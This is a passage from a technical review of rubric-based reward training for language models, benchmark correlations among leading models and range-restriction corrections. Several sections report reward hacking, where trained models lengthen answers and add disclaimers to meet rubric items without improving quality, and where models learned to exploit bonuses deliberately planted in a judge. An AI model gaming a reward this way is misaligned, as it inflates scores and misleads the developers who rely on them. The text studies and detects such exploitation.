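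A developer who cannot afford a panel needs another way to find the turning point. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric, collected ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. As the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, this gap shrinks and their measure rises. In each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward across checkpoints, the saved versions of the model. Any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end.

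### Items that reward content and items that penalize faults

A model can exploit a rubric even if the verifier applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 items from 500 medical rubrics. *Presence-based* items reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. *Absence-based* items penalize faults, such as false statements or invented details. The table shows how often answers met items of each type before and after training with the strong verifier.

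| Type of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, lists and specific facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraints on what to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

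Presence-based items made up most of the reward and accounted for nearly all the improvement. The gain on them raised the overall score by about 13 points, while failing every absence-based item would have lowered it by only about 4. The reward therefore encouraged adding content much more than checking it.

The 2-point fall on absence-based items is less certain. The 500 rubrics have only about two such items each, so the fall could be due to chance. It also came entirely from the constraints, while answers met slightly more of the correctness items. It is safer to conclude that training didn't improve performance on absence-based items than that it reduced it.

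Yang and colleagues looked at which items a model stops meeting if it trains for too long. They compared ordinary training with a version that left out a random half or so of each rubric's items at every step, so that no single item was always there to exploit. At step 600 of the science runs, the model trained this way met 55.9% of items that asked for a comparison, versus 41.9% for ordinary training, and 64.8% of items on limitations, versus 52.4%. The gap was smaller for items that asked for examples (63.4% versus 59.5%). They infer that exploitation makes a model worse at demanding items first. However, their figures compare two models at a single step, so they cannot show the order in which items declined, and each model comes from only one training run.

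### Judgments made without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel judges to compare the trained model with the untrained one on the same 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model for 78.4% when they rated the answers without rubrics. The table gives the average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

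| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

After training, answers met more than twice as many of the rubric items on safety disclaimers, yet their safety rating fell slightly. This shows that a model can meet more rubric items without improving the quality those items are meant to measure.

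Longer answers probably explain much of the decline. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A longer answer contains more claims, so it contains more false ones even if the share of false claims stays the same. The rating scale for factual correctness counted errors, so it indirectly penalized length. A yes-or-no item on correctness scores an answer with two errors the same as one with five, which may be why those items improved while the rating fell.

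The instructions to the judges also favored the untrained model. Judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it closely describes the difference between the two models, so the overall preference partly reflects the instructions. The drop of 2.91 points in conciseness is too large for the instructions alone to explain.

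The changes were smaller on other prompts. On HealthBench, the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24, and answers became 1.7 times as long instead of 2.8 times. The researchers note that HealthBench gives more weight to absence-based items (22.5%), but this cannot explain the smaller decline in ratings, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges did not see them. In science, the model trained with the strong verifier came closer to the untrained model, winning 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

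A study with human judges had a much better result. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the verifier. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to address more items, so the researchers imposed a strict length limit. They also counted an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, including one against overlooked flaws, which in effect added several absence-based conditions to every presence-based item. The study doesn't separate the effect of these precautions from the differences in task, model and judges, but it shows that training on a rubric can produce answers that people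 prefer.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Errors in a reward do not all do the same damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the outcome of training depends mainly on how well the reward ranks the best answers. They start from the ideally tuned model described in the previous section. Let u be the percentile that the reward gives an answer among the original model's answers, from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be that answer's true percentile. If the reward itself runs evenly from 0 to 1, the tuned model's average quality is

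∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The result is also the chance that the tuned model's answer beats a random answer from the original model. The weight e^(u/β) rises steeply with u. At β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards supplies 63% of the tuned model's output. The distance from the original model depends only on β, so the formula compares good and bad rewards at equal distances.

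Zhang and colleagues simulated rewards that rank part of the range in reverse order. Their formula gives the chances of winning shown in the table.

| β | Correct ranking | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed | Best 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 52% | 98% | 92% | 97% |

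If the reward reverses the ranking of the best half of answers, results improve at first and then get worse as training strengthens, much like the HealthBench scores under the weak verifier. If it reverses the ranking of the worst 90%, mild training makes results worse, but strong training comes close to the ideal because the model eventually gives only answers from the correctly ranked top tenth.

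However, reversing only the best 10% does little harm in any row, because the answers that the reward then ranks highest are still better than 90% of the original model's. The simulated reversals also omit a more dangerous error, in which the reward gives its highest scores to bad answers. If the worst 1% of answers received the top 1% of rewards, they would make up 39% of the tuned model's output at β = 0.02. The reward's accuracy matters most among the answers it ranks highest, whether or not they are good. These include poor answers that earn false credit for many items.

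### Refining a rubric on great answers

A rubric often cannot separate two very good answers because both meet nearly all its items. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 such pairs and asked it to revise the rubric to distinguish between the answers. In this case, its changes included adding an item for recommending urgent imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

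To test the method, they refined one set of rubrics on pairs of *good* answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another on pairs of *great* answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third on great answers from 16 models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The last two columns show how often the answer with the higher rubric score in a pair was also the one GPT-4.1 preferred.

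| Rubric | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement, better answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

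In both fields, one great pair helped more than one good pair, and it also led to a higher HealthBench score (0.316 versus 0.291). On general prompts from Chatbot Arena, the two were practically equal, at 33.1% and 32.8%. Four pairs helped more, but the extra rounds of revision may have contributed as much as the quality of the answers.

Ties counted as disagreement, so the low agreement on better answers does not mean that the rubrics ranked them worse than chance. Two answers from the stronger model may also be closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank, as with closely matched translation systems. Comparing the rubrics on the same pairs is more informative. One great pair raised agreement on the better answers by 5.5 percentage points, and one good pair raised it by 1.9. This supports the theory, but agreement on the better answers does not fully explain how good the trained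 models were. The rubrics refined on diverse answers produced the best models, even though their agreement on the better answers was slightly lower than that of the rubrics from four ordinary great pairs.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the results so that differences in taste between writer and judge would not obscure the comparison. The wins therefore measure success by GPT-4.1's standards. Refining rubrics on great answers may also leave the imbalance between content and faults in place. Of the revisions that introduced penalties or prohibitions, 56.5% came from good pairs and 43.5% from great ones, presumably because great answers have fewer obvious faults to penalize.

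### Why a rubric can fail after validation

A rubric may agree well with overall quality before training and poorly afterwards. This can happen because the answers vary less, because they are of a different kind, or because the model has learned to exploit the verifier's errors. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

*Less spread* is ordinary range restriction. If a fraction p of answers meet an item, its variance is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when half meet it to about 0.05 when 95% do. *EvoRubric* (2026) notes that a valid criterion may become uninformative once every answer satisfies it. *RARE* (2026) counted the original rubric items on which all eight answers to a prompt had at some point received full credit. This running total can only rise, but it rose faster late in training.

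In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often every answer to a prompt received the same reward. This happened for 27% to 32% of prompts up to step 800 and for 44% at step 1,000. With only 100 prompts, the increase is barely larger than chance could produce. Equal rewards could also mean that the answers had become nearly identical, in which case harder rubric items would not help.

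The loss of spread can be confined to the training judge. Late in the medical run by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini awarded 98% of the available credit on the training prompts, which left the reward almost no room to distinguish answers. On the separate test prompts, it awarded about 69%, while Claude, a stricter judge, awarded 28%.

Even with a perfect verifier, a *changed population* of answers can make rubric coverage a weaker sign of quality. Before training, answers that covered more of the rubric may also have been better in other ways, because a model that knows the subject well does both. After training, the model may cover more items simply by writing more. The disagreement between judgments with and without the rubric in the medical run is probably an example. *Online rubric elicitation* tries to address this by comparing answers during training and writing new items based on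 the comparisons. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that many of the new items required evidence or practicality, and some required the model to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". A rubric writer who saw only the original model's short answers would have had little reason to include such an item.

An *exploited error* occurs when the verifier gives an answer credit it does not deserve and training makes such answers more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known errors to a judge. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and trained a small model on the total. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus.

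For these six runs, the researchers also calculated the odds ratio between having the feature and being a good answer over the first 60 steps. Exploitation began between steps 301 and 478 in runs where the odds ratio was below 0.9, and between steps 68 and 116 where it was above 0.9. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the starting step is −0.83. This rests on only six runs and leaves out the two in which exploitation never began, but it fits how training works. If good answers tend to lack a feature, rewarding them makes the feature rarer and delays exploitation of the bonus. An error that goes along with quality does little harm to a judge's correlation with quality before training, so the errors that are easiest to miss in validation may be the ones that a model exploits first.

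### Average changes and correlations

In the medical run, average completeness rose while average conciseness fell. This doesn't show that the two criteria are negatively correlated, because the averages can move in opposite directions whatever the correlation among the answers. Suppose completeness and conciseness correlate at 0.5 among the untrained model's answers. If training adds 1.07 to every answer's completeness score and subtracts 2.91 from its conciseness score, the correlation among the trained model's answers is still 0.5.

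Mixing equal numbers of answers from the two models produces another case of Simpson's paradox. The correlation is 0.5 within each model but −0.14 in the mixture, because the difference in averages adds −(1.07 × 2.91)/4 = −0.78 to the covariance.

Mahmoud and colleagues report within-prompt correlations, though none between two criteria, calculated across eight checkpoints for 500 prompts. The share of presence-based items met correlated at 0.53 with length. On 200 of the prompts, it correlated at 0.20 with the number of false claims and at about zero with the share of claims that were false. These correlations combine changes over the course of training with differences between individual answers. Length and the share of items met both grew during training, so they would correlate even if longer answers from any one checkpoint met no more items than shorter ones.

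Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, predicted whether an answer met a rubric item from whether it met the other items. When one answer to a prompt met the item and another did not, the prediction favored the one that met it about 66% of the time. For an item that half of the answers meet, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.28 with the rest of the rubric. The items were therefore positively related among answers to the same prompt, but the study does not report whether training changes that.

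Yang and colleagues calculated correlations between items late in training, but only to check whether each removed item had a near-duplicate among those that remained. They took each removed item's largest correlation with a remaining item, and these averaged 0.41. If each correlation came from 16 answers, the largest of ten would average about 0.4 even among unrelated items. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports the correlation between every pair of its five criteria, and the lowest is 0.45. But it combines 210 attempts by different agents at different tasks, so the correlations may come largely from differences in agent ability and task difficulty.

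To show that training changes the correlations between criteria, researchers would need to sample many answers to each prompt from the model before and after training. A judge not used in training would grade each answer on every criterion. The researchers would then calculate the correlations between criteria across answers to the same prompt, separately for each version of the model. Because rubric items differ from prompt to prompt, the researchers would need to group the items into types, such as facts, disclaimers and constraints. They would also need to report how many answers satisfied each type of item and how reliable the grades were, so that readers could rule out ceiling effects and noise.

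Researchers could get a rough answer from data they already collect. If a rubric has k equally weighted items, each with variance s² among answers to the same prompt, the variance of the reward is

V = s²(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

where c is the average correlation between two items. A study that reported V and s² before and after training would let readers calculate how c had changed. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) already compares such variances, and finds that a single combined reward varies less among answers to the same prompt than separate rewards for groups of criteria. Averaging equally variable scores always has this effect unless they are perfectly correlated, so it is the size of the reduction that carries the information. Even then, an average correlation could stay the same while facts and disclaimers became more closely related and facts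 and constraints less so, which only the correlations between types would reveal.

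## Benchmark correlations among the strongest models

The same statistics apply when the items are models and the criteria are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A leaderboard lists each model's benchmark scores and usually ranks models by their average, a composite score. Most readers look only at the top of the list, so they compare models on the same criteria that put those models there.

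Benchmarks tend to correlate strongly across a wide range of models, because a larger or newer model is usually better at most things. The correlations are often weaker among the best models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites 2025 work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that agreement between benchmarks depends on which models a study compares, how many it compares, and whether it considers the whole ranking or only the top. Two studies from 2026 measured how the correlations change toward the top of a leaderboard, and both attributed the changes to the models, although selection can produce much of what they found.

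### Effective dimensionality

Both studies summarize the correlations with *effective dimensionality*, an estimate of how many independent directions of variation a set of scores contains. The starting point is the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks. Its eigenvalues, written λ, give the variance along each of a set of uncorrelated directions. With k standardized benchmarks there are k eigenvalues, and they add up to k. The effective dimensionality is

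d = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1.8, for how well models do on both benchmarks, and 0.2, for which benchmark they do better on. This gives d = 2² / (1.8² + 0.2²) = 1.22. The value would be 2 if the benchmarks were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix, so the formula can also be written as

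d = k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. Effective dimensionality therefore rises whenever correlations get closer to zero, whatever the reason. Squaring also removes the sign, so a correlation of −0.8 gives the same 1.22 as a correlation of 0.8.

### Keeping the top half of a leaderboard

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated d on three leaderboards, first for all the models and then for the half with the highest mean scores. On all three, d was much higher for the top half. Wang's explanation is that general ability dominates the full set, while among the best models "the residual dimensions become visible."

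We can calculate how much of the rise the cutoff would cause by itself, if scores are normally distributed and every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation. For the set of twelve benchmarks, the steps are:

- Across all models, d = 2.11. By the second formula, q = (12/2.11 − 1)/11 = 0.426, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.653 between each pair.
- With equal correlations, the eigenvalue for the total score is 1 + 11 × 0.653 = 8.18. The other eleven eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.653 = 0.347.
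- Keeping the top half on the total reduces its variance to 36.3% of the original value, so 8.18 becomes 2.97. The other eleven directions are independent of the total and keep their variance.
- The benchmarks still have equal variances, so d = (2.97 + 11 × 0.347)² / (2.97² + 11 × 0.347²) = 4.5.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Models in top half | d, all models | d, top half | Predicted from the cutoff |
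|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended set | 12 | 148 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 229 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 19 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

The cutoff accounts for nearly all of the rise on the extended set, where the 95% interval for the top half is 4.15 to 5.20, and for more than all of the rise on the other two sets. Wang is right that other differences make up a larger share of the variation once models differ less in overall ability. But this would happen even if strong models differed from one another in the same ways as weak ones, so the rise is not evidence that strong models are more specialized.

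Two of Wang's checks on the extended set did not change this conclusion. Adjusting scores for model size raised d in the top half from 4.80 to 5.11, and keeping only the best model from each of 96 families lowered it to 4.33.

The LiveBench figure needs more caution because it comes from only 19 models. The measured d of 4.74 lies above the bootstrap interval of 3.10 to 4.60, which Wang takes as a sign that small samples inflate d. Small samples more likely lower d, because chance alone produces sizable correlations when there are few models. With 19 models, seven unrelated benchmarks would have a measured d of only about 5.3. Resampling the 19 models adds more chance correlation, which would explain why the interval is too low. Allowing for the small sample reduces the predicted d from 5.2 to about 4.4, slightly below the measured value.

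### Stricter cutoffs

Wang also applied several cutoffs to a larger set of 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is a better test. The third column below again assumes equal correlations. The last column allows for one known exception, the correlation of 0.96 between BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge across many subjects).

| Share of models kept | Measured d | Predicted, equal correlations | Predicted, with one near-duplicate pair |
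|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 3.17 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.94 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

At every cutoff, d rises less than selection predicts. Part of the shortfall comes from a pair of benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing, which stay strongly correlated however similar the models' totals are. Other groups of related benchmarks probably explain some of the rest. On the extended set, Wang found that the second-largest direction of variation in the top half separates reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks. Stricter cutoffs on that set raised d to at most 4.86, while the equal-correlation formula predicts 6.9 for the top fifth. Researchers therefore need to explain why benchmarks remain as closely related as they do among strong models.

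In one of Wang's datasets, which covers 31 benchmarks collected by the research group Epoch AI, d fell from 7.12 for 49 models to 5.71 for the best 25, although the cutoff should have raised it. Many scores were missing, and Wang replaced them with averages, which can distort correlations in either direction. Wang treats these figures as only indicative.

### Models with nearly the same total

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, sorted the same 4,576 models by composite score and calculated d for groups of 500, moving up the ranking 200 models at a time. d fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They concluded that scores become "more positively correlated" as models improve, and that the best models vary more because their developers train them in different ways.

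The first conclusion does not follow, because d would also fall if the correlations became more negative. The way Sha and Zhao formed the groups makes negative correlations likely. Models in a group from the middle of the ranking all have nearly the same total. The variance of a total is the sum of the benchmarks' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. If the total hardly varies, the covariance terms must nearly cancel the variances. With k benchmarks of equal spread, the average correlation is then close to −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six benchmarks.

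If the spreads differ, this limit applies to an average that gives more weight to widely spread benchmarks, and the simple average can still be positive. For example, five benchmarks might rise together while a sixth, with a much wider spread, falls enough to offset them. Even then, the low value in the upper middle suggests a strong trade-off between two sets of benchmarks. A d of 1.40 means that one direction accounts for about 84% of the variance in the group, and when the total is nearly fixed, a direction that large has to raise some scores and lower others. Sha and Zhao could confirm the trade-off by reporting the 15 correlations for each group with their signs.

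The recovery among the strongest models may also come from the grouping. The highest and lowest groups include the tails of the distribution, so their composite scores vary much more than those of the middle groups. If composite scores are normally distributed, a group of 500 at either end has about 17% of the variance across all models, compared with about 1% for a group near the middle.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Sha and Zhao center the scores but do not standardize them, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores count for more. On this measure, d is 1.66 across all models, and the largest direction accounts for 75.6% of the variance. Suppose the composite follows that direction, and the remaining variance consists of one medium direction and four small, equal ones. A d of 1.66 then requires the medium direction to account for 17.2% of the variance and each small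 one for 1.8%. Reducing only the composite's variance raises d to about 2.9 at both ends of the ranking and about 2.0 in the middle.

So d would fall and recover even if the benchmarks were related in the same way at every level of ability. The measured drop to 1.40 is larger than that pattern would produce, so the relationship may really change in the upper middle. The higher value at the top needs no special explanation. Sha and Zhao's bootstrap comparison shows that the difference between the top and the upper middle is not due to chance (1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.35), but it cannot identify the cause.

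They also rescaled every benchmark to the same variance within each group, and the overall decline became steeper. This is good evidence that the decline did not come from benchmarks losing their spread near the maximum score. It does not rule out the nearly fixed total as a cause, because later rescaling the benchmarks leaves that total nearly fixed.

Loss of spread did explain a similar decline on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for AI agents to fix. As the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, d fell by 28%. When Sha and Zhao repeated the calculation on only the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%, the decline disappeared.

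### MATH and MuSR

*BenchScope* compares models' scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. The rank correlation between the two is about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 models (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54).

The subset contains every model with public scores on the benchmarks' individual subtasks, whatever its overall score, so it was not selected on a composite, although the reversal resembles the effect of such selection. It includes many well-known models and few obscure ones, so its models are probably better than average. Even so, a score cutoff is not enough to explain the reversal. If scores were normally distributed and the 188 models, which are 4% of the total, were the top 4% on the sum of MATH and MuSR alone, a correlation of 0.5 would fall to about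 −0.45. That cutoff would lower the correlation between the two benchmarks the most, and a cutoff on all six benchmarks would lower it less.

In their introduction, Sha and Zhao call the reversal a case of Simpson's paradox caused by model size, but their results do not support this. Adjusting for the number of parameters changes the correlation in the subset only from −0.635 to −0.625, and the correlation across the leaderboard from about 0.5 to 0.32. The gap between the two shrinks only from about 1.1 to 0.9. The correlation is also negative among the subset's 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (−0.68) and among its 50 larger models (−0.30). On the full leaderboard, it is positive in every subpopulation they checked, including groups of similarly sized models. Later in the paper, they accept that the subset may reflect differences in selection or training style.

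Six of the 15 correlations in the subset are significantly negative, and each of these pairs MATH or IFEval, a test of following instructions, with one of the other four benchmarks. Developers often train finished models on mathematics and instruction following. This pattern could result if the subset mixes models that had a lot of this training with models that had little, and the training did not help with the other benchmarks. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would also have to account for the positive correlations on the full leaderboard, which contains both kinds of model. Until someone finds out what distinguishes the 188 models from the rest, the correlation of −0.64 is poor evidence that improving a model's mathematics worsens its reasoning about stories.

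### How well one score can represent two benchmarks

Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on composite scores. If two standardized benchmarks X and Y have correlation r, the composite that represents both as well as possible is X + Y. Its covariance with X is 1 + r and its variance is 2(1 + r), so its correlation with each benchmark is

(1 + r) / √(2(1 + r)) = √((1 + r)/2)

Giving one benchmark more weight in a two-benchmark composite raises the composite's correlation with that benchmark and lowers its correlation with the other. Among the strongest models, no composite of MATH and MuSR can have a correlation above 0.42 with both benchmarks, so even the best composite shares only about 18% of its variance with each. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, the limit is 0.99.

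Their proof covers weighted sums of the two benchmarks, but the limit applies to any score, including a composite with more benchmarks or a judge's single overall grade. The correlations of a score C with X and with Y add up to the correlation of C with X + Y, multiplied by the standard deviation of X + Y. The sum therefore cannot exceed √(2(1 + r)), and the smaller of the two correlations cannot exceed half of that.

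Selecting models by their combined score on two benchmarks lowers the correlation between the benchmarks, which limits how closely any single score can track both. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.5 across all models, one score can correlate at up to 0.87 with both. Among the top 10% of models by combined score, the benchmarks correlate at −0.33 and the limit falls to 0.58. A composite score can therefore work well for choosing a shortlist but poorly for choosing among the models on it.

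Rankings at the top also depend heavily on the benchmark weights. When Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights 10,000 times, the model that led under equal weights, which ranked 441st on MATH, lost first place in 38% of the trials.

### A wide range of recent models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides a useful contrast with newer models. It uses data from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of July 6, 2026, covering 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. Four of the benchmarks cover paid professional work or agent tasks, and the others include science, coding and long documents.

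Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, which implies an effective dimensionality of about 1.6. Zhu cites an earlier average of 0.73 across 591 models and a different set of tests. Selecting only the leading models of 2026 therefore does not by itself make benchmark scores uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

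This is partly because these models still differ widely in overall ability. Release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores, so many of the comparisons are between older and newer models. Selection would weaken the correlations here too. Starting from an average of 0.79, the equal-correlation formula predicts 0.57 among the top half and 0.36 among the top tenth. A cutoff on the average of twelve benchmarks would leave clearly positive correlations. They would turn negative only if selection shrank the spread of the models' averages to less than about 15% of its original size.

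### Choosing between leading models

Buyers often compare such models, released within a few months of one another and nearly tied on the overall index. Their nearly equal totals make some trade-offs unavoidable, but with twelve benchmarks whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between two benchmarks would be only about −0.09. If two benchmarks show a much stronger trade-off in a group with enough models to measure it, there is probably another cause, such as a difference in training.

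An overall index also predicts individual benchmark scores less accurately within a shortlist than across a whole leaderboard. In Zhu's data, the average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in scores on the four work-related ones. If the buyer considers only the top tenth of models on that average, the formula for a cutoff on one criterion gives about 36%. The benchmark closest to the buyer's own use then deserves more weight than the index.

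Measurement error alone can produce some apparent trade-offs between benchmarks. Suppose several models are equally good at everything, and each benchmark score includes some luck. Among models with the same average score, those that scored higher by luck on one benchmark must have scored lower on others, so the scores correlate negatively even though the models are equally good.

Luck strongly affects rankings at the top of a leaderboard because the gaps between models are small. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 pairs of neighboring models on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant. When two neighbors show a trade-off, each leads on a different benchmark, and each of those leads is measured on fewer questions than the overall score.

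That test assumes that each developer submitted the only version it had. Developers may test several versions privately and release the best, which is best-of-n selection with whole models as the items. Yang and Chen cite a case in which Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on another leaderboard before a release. The more versions a developer tries, the larger a lead must be to count as evidence. One of the three significant leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tested as few as three versions.

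According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, a 2026 study of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agree only weakly. A capable model that does badly on one of them might do well on another, so a single poor result does not show a trade-off between capability and safety.

A buyer can check whether a trade-off is real by testing the shortlisted models on new examples of both tasks. Real differences between the models should reappear, but luck on the original benchmarks will not carry over. If the trade-off persists, the buyer has to choose between the two strengths when picking from current models. This test does not show whether improving one strength in a model would weaken the other. A developer could test that by comparing versions of the same model before and after training it to improve one of them.

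## Validating a rubric on selected or optimized outputs

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 chatbot answers with a rubric, and experts grade the 100 highest-scoring answers. Among those 100, the rubric scores correlate at only 0.25 with the experts' grades. That figure needs no correction if the developer will use the rubric to choose among answers that are already strong. But it is probably too low as an estimate of how well the rubric separates good answers from bad ones across everything the model produces, because the cutoff narrowed the range of scores.

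Researchers have made mistakes in both directions. In 1943 the psychologist Cyril Burt complained of the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging a selection exam by how well it ranked the people it had selected. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote Burt and point to the same error in recent research on medical school admissions. *Predictive validities* (2009) makes the opposite complaint about the GRE, arguing that corrected figures make a test look better than it is for actual decisions. Corrections had raised some of the GRE's correlations from 0.24 to 0.38 and from 0.25 to 0.50. The objection is fair if a committee's applicants are as similar to one another as its current students. But most committees choose from a much more varied group, for which the uncorrected figure is too low.

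The developer therefore has to define the pool before calculating anything. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* says the main problem in correcting for range restriction is finding the variance of the right reference population. Millard and colleagues dealt with this by stating their target populations in advance, such as British residents aged 20 to 40 for the Avon study, and measuring bias relative to those. A developer could specify its pool as "the current model's answers to users' medical questions, before any filtering".

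### Correcting for a cutoff on the rubric score

If the developer kept answers by rubric score alone, it can estimate the correlation among all 1,000 by running the formula for a cutoff on one criterion backwards. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* lists the result as Case 2 of the corrections that the psychologist Robert Thorndike described:

corrected r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

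Here r is the correlation in the selected set, and u is the standard deviation of the rubric scores in the pool divided by their standard deviation in the selected set. Keeping the top 10% of normally distributed scores gives u = 2.43, so in the example

corrected r = 0.25 × 2.43 / √(1 − 0.0625 + 0.0625 × 5.90) = 0.53

For this correction, the developer needs rubric scores for the whole pool but expert grades only for the answers it kept. According to Le and Schmidt (2006), it is by far the most widely used correction, even though employers and universities rarely select on one score alone. It suits a developer who applies a strict cutoff to rubric scores better than it suits most of the studies that use it.

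The correction also widens the margin of error. With 100 graded answers, the 95% interval for r runs from 0.06 to 0.43, and the corrected interval runs from 0.14 to 0.75. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, simulated groups of 500 applicants. When they selected the top 10%, or 50 people, the errors in the corrected correlations had a standard deviation of 0.24. They advise against correcting if fewer than 30% of the pool remains. That advice makes sense for 50 people but is too cautious for large sets of chatbot answers, because with 5,000 selected answers the standard deviation would be about 0.024.

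Even with a large sample, the correction is unreliable unless the relationship follows a straight line with constant scatter, because the formula extends a line fitted to the best answers down to answers that nobody graded. Held and Foley (1994), in *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas*, checked this on 147,288 US Navy applicants who had all taken the same aptitude tests. They treated one test as the outcome, so they knew its correlation with the others in the whole pool. When they selected applicants on a combined verbal and arithmetic score, the simple formula overestimated the correlation, and the error grew as the cutoff became stricter. The combined scores were slightly bunched toward the top, which left little spread above a high cutoff and inflated the correction. Judges that give high grades to almost everything produce much stronger bunching, so overcorrection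 is a serious risk with their scores.

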